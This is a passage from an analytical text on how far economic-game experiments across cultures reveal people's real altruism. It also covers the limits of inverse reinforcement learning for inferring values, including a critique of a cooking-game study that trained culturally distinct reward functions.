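Wang and Navarro-Martinez raised the correlation between game choices and daily behavior. They ran four versions of the dictator game with students in Barcelona, each more like a real request for a donation than the one before. A few days later, the students crossed a campus square where a woman with a bucket was collecting for a charity. Weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded whether they followed the links. About 100 students played each version and also encountered the collector.

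| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's money, another student receives it | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Researcher's money, a charity receives it | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Money the player has earned, a charity receives it | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earned money, handed to a collector in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Having players earn the money made the biggest difference, because it is easier to be generous with a windfall. When the researcher provided the money, people who later gave nothing in the square still gave an average of €1.96 out of €5 to charity.

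With a correlation of 0.65, the game would rank two people correctly about 73 percent of the time. But by that point the game was almost the same as the situation it predicted. In both, a woman with a bucket said nearly the same words on behalf of a charity. The result is good evidence that people respond similarly to similar requests a few days apart, but not that the game measured a broader concern for others, since it didn't predict who would be interested in volunteering. The correlation between the two real behaviors was only 0.02 among 366 people.

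An IRL system that learned from the last version of the game could decide reasonably well how much to give to a street collector on a person's behalf. But treating what it learned as a general measure of how much she cares about others would not help it predict whether she wants to give up her Saturdays to help them.

### Games with known recipients

In small-scale societies, researchers have made games more realistic by letting players see who will receive what they give. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) did this with 290 Agta hunter-gatherers from 18 camps in the Philippines, in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*. Each player saw their own photograph next to those of up to ten camp-mates, then placed tokens, each worth 125 grams of rice, on the photographs of the people who should get them. There was always one fewer token than photographs, so at least one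 person got nothing. In a second game, the camp-mates started with the rice, and the player could take it from them.

Agta players kept an average of 63 percent of the rice in the first game, but camp averages ranged from 27 to 100 percent. Differences between camps accounted for about 43 percent of the variance. In the dictator games of the second cross-cultural project, where recipients were anonymous, differences between communities at the same site accounted for only 4.5 percent of the variance. The Agta may vary more from place to place than other peoples do. It is also plausible that anonymity hides local differences, because it removes the relationships that vary from camp to camp.

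In six of the camps, Smith and colleagues also asked each household every evening whom it had given food to and received food from, over 103 days in total. In three camps, households tended to give food to those that gave food to them. In the other three, this tendency was weaker and not statistically significant.

| | Camps with reciprocal food sharing (87 players) | Other camps (44 players) |
|---|---|---|
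| Rice kept in the first game | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Rice taken from others in the second game | 66.5% | 87.9% |

Players were more generous in the camps where households reliably returned one another's gifts. Smith and colleagues describe this as the first measured match between games and real cooperation in a small-scale society. However, they compared only six camps, and they did not report whether individuals who gave away more rice in the game also gave away more food in daily life, which Gurven and Winking had tested.

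The researchers propose that people give when they expect to see one another again. Players in stable camps gave far more and took far less. The model predicts that players would give 68 percentage points more in a camp where nobody comes or goes than in one whose membership changes completely. Stable camps were also closer to town, so something else about life near town may partly explain the difference. If the researchers' explanation is right, a machine that watched an Agta woman in an unstable camp would learn that she keeps nearly everything, and would wrongly predict that she would still do so after settling among people she trusted.

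Pisor and colleagues describe several other games in which players know something about the recipients. In one, Tsimane' players divided coins among strangers whose photographs, names and ethnic groups they could see. They were 60 percent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they thought had good access to markets, and gave more to other Tsimane'. Both favoritism towards their own people and concern for those in need may have influenced these choices. In interviews, players often said they wanted to help whoever was in greater need, and the Tsimane' commonly believe that they have less than other groups. An observer who saw only how the coins were divided would infer only favoritism.

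On the island of Yasawa in Fiji, players chose among photographs of people from their own community and could give them coins, take coins from them, or pay to reduce what they received. Players were two to three times as likely to relate these games to daily life as people in neighboring communities who had played the standard anonymous games. They gave to help the "weak" and paid to punish "moneyheads". Because the choices were confidential, players were more willing to punish than the researcher had expected from living among them.

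### What people would do and what they can do

A game can measure a player's preferences accurately even if the player behaves differently in daily life. Pisor and colleagues distinguish private-world preferences, which are what people would do with as few constraints as possible, from real-world preferences, which are what they do given their limited resources, their obligations and the reactions of others. A game in which the researcher provides the money and keeps choices confidential is meant to measure private-world preferences, so choices in the game should not always match what people do in daily life.

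Their main example comes from a fishing community on the Pacific coast of Colombia, where many people had fled the country's internal conflicts. One of the team, Cody Ross, had 93 people play the three photograph games from Fiji, with members of their own community as recipients. He compared their choices with the gifts of food and money that people reported giving in everyday life.

In both daily life and the game, people gave more to relatives, friends and members of their own ethnic group. But people who were short of food or depressed were less likely than others to give in daily life, and just as likely to give in the game. In the taking game, where players could leave coins for everyone, they tended to spare people who could not work or did not have enough to eat, and to take from those with more possessions. Most players said afterwards that they saw the games, especially the taking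 game, as a chance to do the right thing.

This is reasonable evidence that some people give little because they have little. But people reported their own daily gifts, and with 93 players the study could have missed a moderate difference in the game. If players saw the game as a chance to do the right thing, as they said, it eased their lack of money but may also have added pressure to look good in their own eyes.

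Suppose a woman gives away a fixed share g of whatever she has beyond her household's needs:

gift = g × (money − need)

Two neighbors each need 20 a week for their households, and both give away the same share, g = 0.3, of any money beyond that. The woman earns 20, so she gives nothing. The man earns 40, so he gives 0.3 × 20 = 6. If a researcher hands each of them an extra 10 in a game, both give away 3 of it. He therefore looks generous in daily life and she does not, even though they make the same choice in the game.

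An AI system that learned only from her daily life would conclude that she doesn't give. If she found a job that paid 40, the system would still give nothing, though she would want to give 6. A system that learned only from the game would conclude that she gives away 30 percent of any money she receives, so it would give away 6 of the 20 her household needs. To act well for her in both situations, a system has to learn g and know what she needs.

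So when a lack of money or food limits a person's choices, an AI should learn what she would do without that limit, then act within it. In IRL, this means the reward function should represent what she cares about, while the description of her situation should include her lack of money or food. Neither her choices in the game nor the record of her daily gifts is enough on its own.

Obligations are harder, because people may value them. Suppose a fisherman gives part of every catch to a cousin who asks for it, but gives the cousin nothing in a confidential game. A machine that treated his choice in the game as his true preference might help him hide his fish. He might welcome the help, but the cousin may feed him when he catches nothing, and he may think a decent man shares with his family even when he doesn't feel like it. In that case, what he does under obligation is closer to his values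 than what he does in private. The same uncertainty applies to the players in Fiji who punished more in the game than they would in public. Some may have wished they could punish openly, and others may be glad, on reflection, that village life restrains them.

The preferences people have in private therefore should not automatically count as their values. It would be better to ask the fisherman whether he would want the obligation to share to disappear for everyone, including the people who have to share with him.

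### Testing the same people again

If a choice reflects a lasting value, the same person should make a similar choice years later. Chuang and Schechter (2015) tested this in rural Paraguay with almost a decade of data on the same people. The participants' answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but their choices in experiments on risk, patience and social preferences were not. For attitudes to risk, the correlations between earlier and later choices were close to zero and estimated fairly precisely. For social preferences, they were larger but less certain, so those choices may have been somewhat stable.

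Chuang and Schechter found no systematic evidence that shocks in people's lives, such as a lost harvest, affected how they played. That makes it more likely that the players' choices changed because they understood the game differently the second time, or because a single choice in a game is a noisy measure.

Stable survey answers don't necessarily measure values better than game choices do. Someone may describe herself as generous all her life without being so. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) tested whether survey questions predicted how students in Tehran played the corresponding games. Questions that described a game and asked what the student would do predicted behavior reasonably well. More general questions did not, except those about altruism. So a person may describe herself the same way for years, and the description may still have little to do with what she does with real money.

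Low correlations over time also have a statistical explanation that involves no change in anyone's values. Suppose that each person has a typical gift, that typical gifts vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that on any given day a person's gift departs from her typical one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected correlation between two gifts from the same people is the variance between people divided by the total variance:

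10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5

If typical gifts vary by only 5 points, because people in the village follow much the same custom, the correlation falls to 25/125 = 0.2. The day-to-day noise is the same, but people are now so similar that it easily changes their order. A low correlation can therefore come from a community with a firm shared rule. Nitsch et al. (2022) found a similar pattern in data on more than 1,600 participants. Measures of how rationally people choose had moderate to poor reliability, mainly because people differed little from one another rather than because measurement error was large.

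Researchers can reduce noise by averaging many choices. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2022), in *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior*, describe an experiment in which people played 16 variants of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Choices in any two variants had an average correlation of 0.36. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k such choices:

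R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

When r is 0.36, reliability is 0.36 for one choice, 0.69 for four, and 0.90 for all 16. The 0.90 matches the figure from the experiment.

This matters for the weak link between games and daily life, because noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The correlation we should expect to see is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of game × reliability of daily measure)

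If the true correlation is 0.5, and one choice in a game and one act in daily life each have a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, not far from the 0.14 in the pooled studies. If both reliabilities were 0.90, it would be 0.45. These inputs are assumptions, but the example shows that a moderate true correlation can look weak when each behavior is measured only once.

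Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, had participants play three games on seven occasions and report their helpful acts over 14 days. The games predicted single acts poorly, but they predicted behavior much better as the researchers added up more acts and more rounds. Haesevoets and colleagues report a smaller gain for personality. One game had an average correlation of 0.14 with personality measures of concern for others, and five games combined had 0.21.

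These results are evidence against the view that games measure only how people play games. They are less helpful when a machine has to make a particular decision, because averaging treats all differences between situations as noise, and some of those differences may reflect exactly what the person wants. A woman who gives money but never volunteers may have good reasons for both. On average, she would look moderately helpful, and a machine that acted on that average might sign her up for a shift at the food bank and cut her donations. Two weeks of records also can't show that a tendency lasts for years.

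### A repeat among the Tsimane'

In the first cross-cultural project, Tsimane' dictators gave 32 percent of the stake on average. About fifteen years later, Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2017) ran the dictator game with 109 Tsimane' adults and teenagers in four villages, and the average gift was 5.9 percent (*Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*).

The gap of 26 percentage points is larger than the 21-point range of average dictator gifts across all the populations in the second cross-cultural project. It is too large to be chance, and differences between villages don't easily explain it either. When Gurven and colleagues compared nine other Tsimane' villages, even the least generous village gave 28 percent.

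Sorokowski and colleagues tested whether people share goods more readily than money. Each Tsimane' player received ten one-boliviano coins, ten small packs of cookies or ten fish hooks. The type of item made no detectable difference, and the median gift was zero in all three groups, so a dislike of sharing cash probably doesn't explain the low gifts. In Poland, 85 people recruited on university campuses played with coins, candy bars or pens, and their median gift was half.

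Sorokowski and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. Players in the earlier study also played other games, which may have made them think about reciprocity. The Tsimane' also became more involved in the market economy between the two studies, and Gurven had suggested that households that can rely on purchased goods may share less. This is possible, but Sorokowski and colleagues also say that the gap between the Tsimane' and the Poles fits earlier evidence that people in more market-integrated societies are more generous. If more contact with markets makes the Tsimane' less generous, the same process can't straightforwardly explain why Poles give more.

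The stakes also differed. Players divided 20 bolivianos in the earlier study and 10 bolivianos, or goods of about the same value, in the later one. The formula from the Colombian example shows how one rule could lead players to give very different shares at these two stakes. Suppose that Tsimane' players in both studies wanted to keep 9 bolivianos before giving anything away, and then gave 58 percent of the rest. They would give 0.58 × 11 = 6.4 of the 20 bolivianos, or 32 percent, but 0.58 × 1 = 0.58 of the 10 bolivianos, or about 6 percent.

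A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit any two results, so the fit is not evidence that the Tsimane' followed such a rule. Students' behavior in the ultimatum game changes little when the stakes are much larger, which is some evidence against it. But the calculation shows that a fall from 32 to 6 percent could happen without anyone's values changing. Researchers could test this cheaply by returning to the same villages and randomly giving half of the players 10 bolivianos and the other half 20.

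Procedures may have mattered as well. When Gurven ran the dictator game in Cosincho in 2002, he gave each player a separate payment for showing up and asked test questions until the player answered them correctly. Sorokowski and colleagues mention neither a show-up payment nor test questions. A player who isn't sure that the other person exists, or that the researcher will pass the coins on, has little reason to give any away.

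An IRL system trained on the first study would learn that a Tsimane' villager likes to give away a third of a windfall, while one trained on the second would learn that she likes to keep nearly all of it.

### How far results repeat

The Tsimane' case is extreme, and it does not show that economic games are unreliable in general. Pisor and colleagues say that the standard games generally give replicable results within Western populations. Four societies also gave similar results when they repeated the ultimatum game in the second cross-cultural project. The wallet experiment in China is more like the Tsimane' case, because its result depended heavily on what the researchers counted as honesty.

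Pisor and colleagues also point out that adapting a game to local life, as Smith and colleagues did with the Agta, makes it more realistic but harder to compare with games played elsewhere. Their solution is to test the same idea in each place instead of repeating the exact procedure. If a theory predicts that people will give more to neighbors in need, for example, researchers can test that with rice in one place and coins in another. They should expect a difference in the same direction but not of the same size.

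Some evidence suggests that the directions of effects carry over from the laboratory better than amounts do. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2014) compared the effects of the same kinds of experimental changes inside and outside the laboratory and found a rank correlation of 0.73. Coppock and Green caution that researchers choose which pairs of experiments to compare, which could distort this figure. Still, it is much higher than the 0.14 for individuals, which makes sense because an experimental effect is a difference between averages, so the quirks of individual players largely cancel out. Laboratory experiments can therefore correctly show that people give more when they have not earned the money, but be of little use for identifying which people are generous.

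Group averages are less noisy than individual choices, and results from the Agta camps show that they can match daily life when the game resembles it. But averages from anonymous games can still mislead. The Hadza and the Aché both share food widely, yet in the first project's ultimatum game the Hadza offered an average of 33 percent and the Aché offered 48 percent.

The Tsimane' results also show that a group's average depends on how the game was run as well as on who played. A comparison between two groups is more reliable if the same team ran the same game with both, for the same stakes and in the same season. Neither the 32 percent figure nor the 5.9 percent figure should be given to a learning system as a fact about how generous the Tsimane' are.

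## An AI that learned altruism by observing players of a cooking game

Researchers at the University of Washington have built a small learning system of the kind these experiments cast doubt on. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to compute separate reward functions for White Americans and Latino Americans from how each group played the same video game. They argue that no single moral code would suit every culture, so AI systems should learn values as children do, by observing the people around them.

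### The kitchen game

The 300 participants, 190 White and 110 Latino, played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial game about cooking against the clock. Each player controls a chef who puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl and delivers the soup for 10 points. Two chefs work in neighboring kitchens for 60 seconds and keep separate scores. The chef on the right has to walk much farther for onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this leaves her less time to make her own soups.

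According to the University of Washington, participants did not know that the second chef was always a bot. In Rounds 1 and 3, participants had the better kitchen, and the bot called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. In Round 2, participants had the worse kitchen, and the bot gave onions to only a random half of them.

In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues had predicted a gap in this direction because earlier research describes Latinos as more collectivist. But the gap was statistically significant only in Round 1. In Round 3, participants who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others hardly changed. Since the researchers assigned the help at random, this is good evidence that a single minute of receiving help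 made people give more.

An observer who arrived two rounds later could therefore have learned something different. If White participants who had received help also doubled their sharing, it rose from 0.14 to 0.28 onions per soup, more than Latino participants shared in Round 1.

Everyone earned a flat $2, so participants who shared an onion lost points but no money. The kitchen game is therefore not an economic game in the usual sense. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a payout for points may have widened the difference between the groups.

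### From onions to a reward function

To train their agents, the researchers cut the recordings of Round 1 into short traces. Each trace starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when she puts it in her own pot or on the shared counter. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 ended at the counter. The researchers made four training sets from the traces: those of Latino participants, those of White participants, those that ended in sharing, and those that did not.

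They described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the chef's distance from the pot, whether she is holding an onion, and whether the other chef has one. A small neural network turns these numbers into a reward. It starts with arbitrary rewards, and training then repeats three steps:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behavior that earns a high total reward under the current reward function.
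2. The program compares how often this behavior leads to each situation with how often the participants got into it.
3. It raises the reward for situations that participants reached more often than the agent did, and lowers it for those they reached less often.

Suppose participants leave 16 percent of their onions on the counter and the agent leaves 5 percent. Training then raises the reward for leaving an onion there until the agent does so about as often as people do. Because the method infers reward from frequency, if it works, an agent trained on the group that shared more will learn a higher reward for sharing, whatever the group's reasons were.

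Oliveira and colleagues compared the agents using a sharing ratio, which is the average learned reward along traces that ended in sharing divided by the average along traces that ended in cooking. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed in order by the agents trained on Latino participants, on White participants, and only on cooking. Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for onions in one's own pot, but the one learned from Latino participants gave more for an onion on the counter and for the other chef holding one. Researchers can inspect a learned reward function in this way, which is an advantage over a program that merely copies behavior.

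### New kitchens and simulated money

The researchers next put the agents in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in all six, which shows that the difference the agents learned carries over to new layouts. The human participants had played only in the original kitchen, so the agents' behavior in the new ones could not be compared with theirs.

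The last test replaces onions with money. The agent starts with 5 units and another simulated player with 2. At every step both pay expenses of 1 or 2 units, and now and then both receive a salary, which is larger for the agent. The agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

The learned reward function covered onions but not money, so the researchers manually changed "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource", keeping the learned rewards. For every agent, having money was worth 1 and running out carried a penalty of 1. When the other player had money, that was worth 0.08 to the agent trained on White participants and 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants, which donated more often.

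A rough calculation shows why it would. Suppose the other player has run out, and a donation keeps them in money for one step. If the donation later leaves the agent without money for one step, the agent loses the 1 it gets for having money and pays the penalty of 1. If we ignore the difference between earlier and later rewards, donating is worthwhile when

w > 2p

where w is the reward for the other player's having money and p is the chance that the donation will leave the agent with nothing for a step. The agent trained on White participants donates when p is below 4 percent, and the one trained on Latino participants when p is below 13.5 percent. So once the researchers had made the connection, the second agent was bound to donate at least as often as the first. The test shows that a learned reward can drive behavior in a new task, but it is not evidence that the agents had learned a general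 value.

No humans played the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues say future research should test whether Latino and White participants differ in it as the agents did, and that if they don't, the AI is culturally misaligned. It is also unclear whether a reward for the other chef having an onion is a reward for helping, because in the kitchen that chef often carries onions it fetched without any help.

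### How much the group gap can support

An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports a gap of 0.40 standard deviations between the groups. This means a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61 percent of the time, by the method used earlier for ultimatum offers. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variance in sharing.

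Gender also accounts for part of the gap. Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more than women, and that this effect was twice as large as the difference between the groups. Men made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but only 22 percent of the White participants. The group difference remained significant when the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the agents on traces that were not adjusted for it. If the effect of group is c, the effect of gender is 2c, and the two add up, the raw gap is c + 0.26 × 2c = 1.52c. About a third of what the agents learned as a cultural difference would then be due to the higher proportion of men among the Latino participants.

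A few people may also have had a large influence on the agents. A soup takes three onions, so sharing 0.14 to 0.24 onions per soup means giving away between 4 and 8 percent of one's onions, but the figure in the training traces is 16 percent. Oliveira and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. It could come from participants who gave away onions but delivered no soup, because their traces count toward the 16 percent while their onions per soup cannot be calculated.

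Even a well-established gap would not show why people shared. Some participants may have cared about the other chef. Others may have thought it rude to ignore a call for help, or may not have cared much about their score when their pay didn't depend on it. The researchers point out that they did not measure what participants believed or intended.

The 2025 paper claims less than the 2023 version, which described AI systems acquiring a community's moral codes. It calls the work a proof of concept, and notes that the features were specific to one game and that an AI could also learn a group's prejudices. It cites Cronk's trust game with the Maasai as a reason to train on many contexts. In the University of Washington release, the senior author, Rajesh Rao, was more optimistic. He suggests that companies could use the approach to tune a model to a culture before deploying it there, and expects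 it to scale with more, and more varied, data. Whether more data would help depends on the kind of data.

### Why many reward functions fit the same behavior

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behavior does not single out a reward function. If every outcome has the same reward, any behavior is optimal. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change what a person should do. And two substantially different reward functions can make the same actions optimal in the environment where the observer is watching. The first two problems are fairly harmless, but the third can cause a machine to make serious mistakes.

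Suppose a chef always shares her onion, which is worth 0.8 to her in her own pot. Perhaps she likes the act of giving, or perhaps she likes the other chef to have an onion, a reward she counts at 90 percent of its value because it comes one step later.

| | She likes to give | She likes the other chef to have an onion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for leaving the onion on the counter | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward one step later if the other chef has it | 0 | 1 |
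| Value of sharing if the onion always arrives | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Value of sharing if half the onions get lost | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

In the original kitchen, sharing is worth 0.9 under both reward functions, so the player shares under either one, and watching her for a year would not reveal which function is right. If half the onions get lost, she should keep sharing under the first function but cook for herself under the second. A machine that had learned the wrong function would then make the wrong choice for her, even though it had predicted her perfectly until then.

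The same problem arises for every reward function. Methods like the one Oliveira and colleagues used assume that people usually, but not always, take the better action:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here P(a | s) is the chance that a person takes action a in situation s, the sum runs over all the actions b open to her, and σ is how random her choices are. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r(s, a) plus the discounted value of everything that follows. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, behavior reveals only the differences in Q between actions. It doesn't show how much of Q comes now and how much later. So one can pick any number h(s) for each situation and replace r with

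r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average h of the next situation) − h(s)

where β is the discount, 0.9 in the example. The behavior stays exactly the same. The table above is a case of this, with h equal to 1 when the other chef has the onion and 0 otherwise.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that even perfect knowledge of a person's behavior does not fully determine their rewards. With 10 situations and 2 actions in each, there are 20 rewards to find. The behavior supplies only 10 numbers, the probability of one of the two actions in each situation, so 10 remain undetermined.

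This may not matter if a machine only has to act in familiar conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that applied IRL to 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. New trips resemble old ones, so the model can recommend good routes without representing why drivers avoid a hill. Learning values is harder because an AI would also have to apply them in unfamiliar conditions.

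### A giver who is watched and then alone

These results depend on the assumption that people pursue their goals well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, an observer sees only a person's actions, which come from a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes).

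Suppose a woman gives away 30 out of 100 when her neighbors are watching and 5 when she is alone. An AI that manages her money has to decide how much to give when nobody is watching.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the machine should give in private |
|---|---|---|
| To give 30 | Well in public, but gives in to temptation alone | 30 |
| To give 5 | Well alone, but gives in to pressure in public | 5 |
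| To give 5, and to look generous | Well in both cases | 5 |
| To give as little as possible | Badly in both cases | 0 |

The second and third explanations imply the same private gift but different public ones. A machine should give 5 in public if she would like to resist the pressure, and 30 if she wants the reputation.

It would not help to watch her in more places. Write each gift as

gift = v + e

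where v is what she wants to give and e is her error in that setting. Two settings give two equations with three unknowns, namely v and two errors. If v is 30, the errors are 0 in public and −25 in private. If v is 5, they are 25 and 0. At church, at the market or in an anonymous game, each new gift adds one equation and one new error, so there is always one unknown too many.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function fits any behavior when paired with the right planner. They also show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function, and some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the woman wants nothing and her planner just produces her behavior. In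 another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. In a third, she wants the reverse of everything she does and always fails.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a program describes a woman who wants to help people and is fairly good at it, adding two minus signs makes it describe a woman who wants to harm people but is so bad at it that she helps them just as much. The two programs are almost the same length and predict the same behavior.

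Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation a reasonable person would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each of many biases affects each decision. Even if they are wrong about this, the problem with opposites remains.

People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. In the example, assuming that nobody gives too much by mistake when alone would rule out any v below 5, and assuming that what she does alone is what she wants would set v at 5. The second assumption would be a poor one to make about a fisherman who thinks a decent man shares even when he doesn't feel like it.

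Such assumptions may differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. A developer in Seattle who decides which Tsimane' or Pashtun choices are errors is adding values to the system as well as reading them from the data. Asking the people themselves is better, though Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even the order of the questions can change their answers.

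### What observing people in several environments adds

If people do choose well apart from random noise, observing them in more environments helps a great deal. Watching the chef when half the onions get lost would show whether she likes to give or likes the other chef to have an onion. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward function, apart from an added constant, by watching someone act on the same rewards in two environments that differ enough. The observer can also recover it by watching two people who have the same rewards but differ in patience, provided that their actions affect what happens next in enough different ways.

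In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify a person's reward function. The observer doesn't know the total future reward the person can expect from each situation in each environment, so with 10 situations and two environments, 20 numbers are unknown. Comparing the person's behavior in the two environments gives equations relating these numbers, and the reward function is identifiable exactly when the equations determine 19 of the 20. The last number depends on a constant added to every reward, which never affects behavior. If the second environment is a copy of the first, the equations determine too few numbers. Rolland and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes predict behavior in a third environment without fully identifying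 the reward function.

They also prove that if part of the situation changes by itself, whatever people do, then no number of people or environments is enough to learn how much people value it. For example, a farmer may love or hate rain, but she can't cause it, so her choices never show how much she would give up to have more. This is harmless as long as nobody else can change the rain either. But a machine that controls an irrigation system could change how much water her fields get, and it would have to know how much she wants more water, which her past behavior could not reveal.

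Other research relaxes the assumption that people choose well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several people who all fall short of the best behavior. The observer sets in advance a limit on how far short each person falls, and keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Each new person can rule out more reward functions. The method worked in a simulated grid world and in training a language model.

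Kim and colleagues also show that a version of the maximum-entropy approach, the family of methods Oliveira and colleagues used, can remain wrong by a fixed amount in cases where their own method gets arbitrarily close to the right answer. This happens because maximum-entropy methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't what serves them best.

The new method works only if the chefs it observes place the same value on giving. Say an onion in a chef's own pot is worth 1 to her and an onion given away is worth w. The observer assumes that each chef's mistakes lose her at most 0.2 per onion. One chef never shares, so her w is at most 1.2. Another shares everything, so her w is at least 0.8. If both have the same w, it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. But if the first chef's w is 0.3 and the second's is 1.5, the method still returns 0.8 to 1.2, which is wrong for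 both, and the observer can't detect the error from their behavior.

### How the assumptions fare in economic games

The proofs require the reward function to stay the same across environments. In economic games it often doesn't, at least if it is a function of money. Maasai men gave less after hearing one sentence about osotua, though the rules and payoffs were identical. An observer can keep the reward function the same by treating the frame as part of the situation, as the norm-based utility model does. But the theorem of Rolland and colleagues requires the same situations in both environments, and the plain game and the osotua game would then have none in common. The observer could apply what it learned from one game to the other only with a further assumption, such as that respect for norms is the same in both.

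The observer also has to know what people expect to happen. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Proposers in small-scale societies seem to have been too pessimistic about refusals, and students in Morocco expected less from one another than students in Britain did. An observer that assumes accurate beliefs will treat such expectations as part of what people want. When the goal is obvious, the observer can infer beliefs from behavior instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming, safely, that they want to win. In a dictator game, the observer can't assume the goal, because that is what it is trying to learn.

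People from the same group don't reliably share a reward function either. Most of the variation in ultimatum game offers was within societies, so pooling data from members of one society may be like pooling data from the two chefs with w = 0.3 and w = 1.5.

Changing the environment can still be very informative. For example, economists sometimes keep the researcher from seeing what each person gives, or use contribution tables to separate a person's attitude toward contributing from her beliefs about what others will contribute.

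Oliveira and colleagues had a good opportunity of this kind because they randomly varied whether participants received help. But they trained their agents only on Round 1, and the 18 numbers describe only the present moment, so a reward function built from those numbers cannot represent "I help people who have helped me". Round 3 suggests that many participants followed a rule like this. Training on both rounds, with a 19th number for help already received, would let the agents learn it.

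Missing features and wrong assumptions about how people choose are forms of misspecification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyzes how much misspecification common methods can tolerate, and concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate it, or the ambiguity of rewards, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has the more modest goal of finding a reward function that leads a player to respond to others roughly as the true one would, even if the rewards it assigns are wrong. This too can be impossible for an observer who sees only one fixed pair of strategies. The market version of the ultimatum game shows how little one pattern of play can reveal, because selfish and fair-minded proposers bid alike.

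### Learning several values at once

Some recent projects try to learn how people weigh several values against one another. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own reward function and describe a person's value system as a set of weights:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Researchers name the relevant values in advance. The program then learns what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. It learns the meanings partly from comparisons showing which of two courses of action serves a value better. These comparisons add information, since choices alone would not show whether someone took a road because it was safe or because it was quick.

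Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The weights that drivers gave to different values were harder to learn because the values were correlated. If the fastest road always uses the least fuel, a driver who takes it could care about speed or fuel. Her choices reveal how she weighs the two only when a faster road uses more fuel. Market integration was hard to separate from settlement size because they were also correlated.

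*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to groups. The program learns a shared meaning for each value, groups people who weight the values similarly, and finds a way of acting that suits each cluster. This seems a better starting point than sorting people by ethnicity, which predicted little about who shared onions. Generous White and Latino participants could end up in the same cluster. But people in one cluster can still act for different reasons, which the program could detect only if their answers to the comparisons differed.

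Finding out what individuals value is also a different task from deciding what a group should do. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) treats the group decision as a problem of negotiation or social choice (rules such as voting that turn many people's preferences into one decision). Training one reward function on every player's handling of onions skips that step and gives the most weight to whoever handled the most onions. A group is unlikely to choose that way of settling its values.

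The two 2026 projects evaluated their methods in simulated environments. Simulations can show that an algorithm recovers the weights its designers put in, but for people there are no known weights to check against. Researchers could start inexpensively by running the missing half of the cooking-game study. They could pay participants for each soup, have them play the donation task with real money a month later, and then ask which of their choices they would want a machine to repeat.

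## Language models trained on human choices and cultural data

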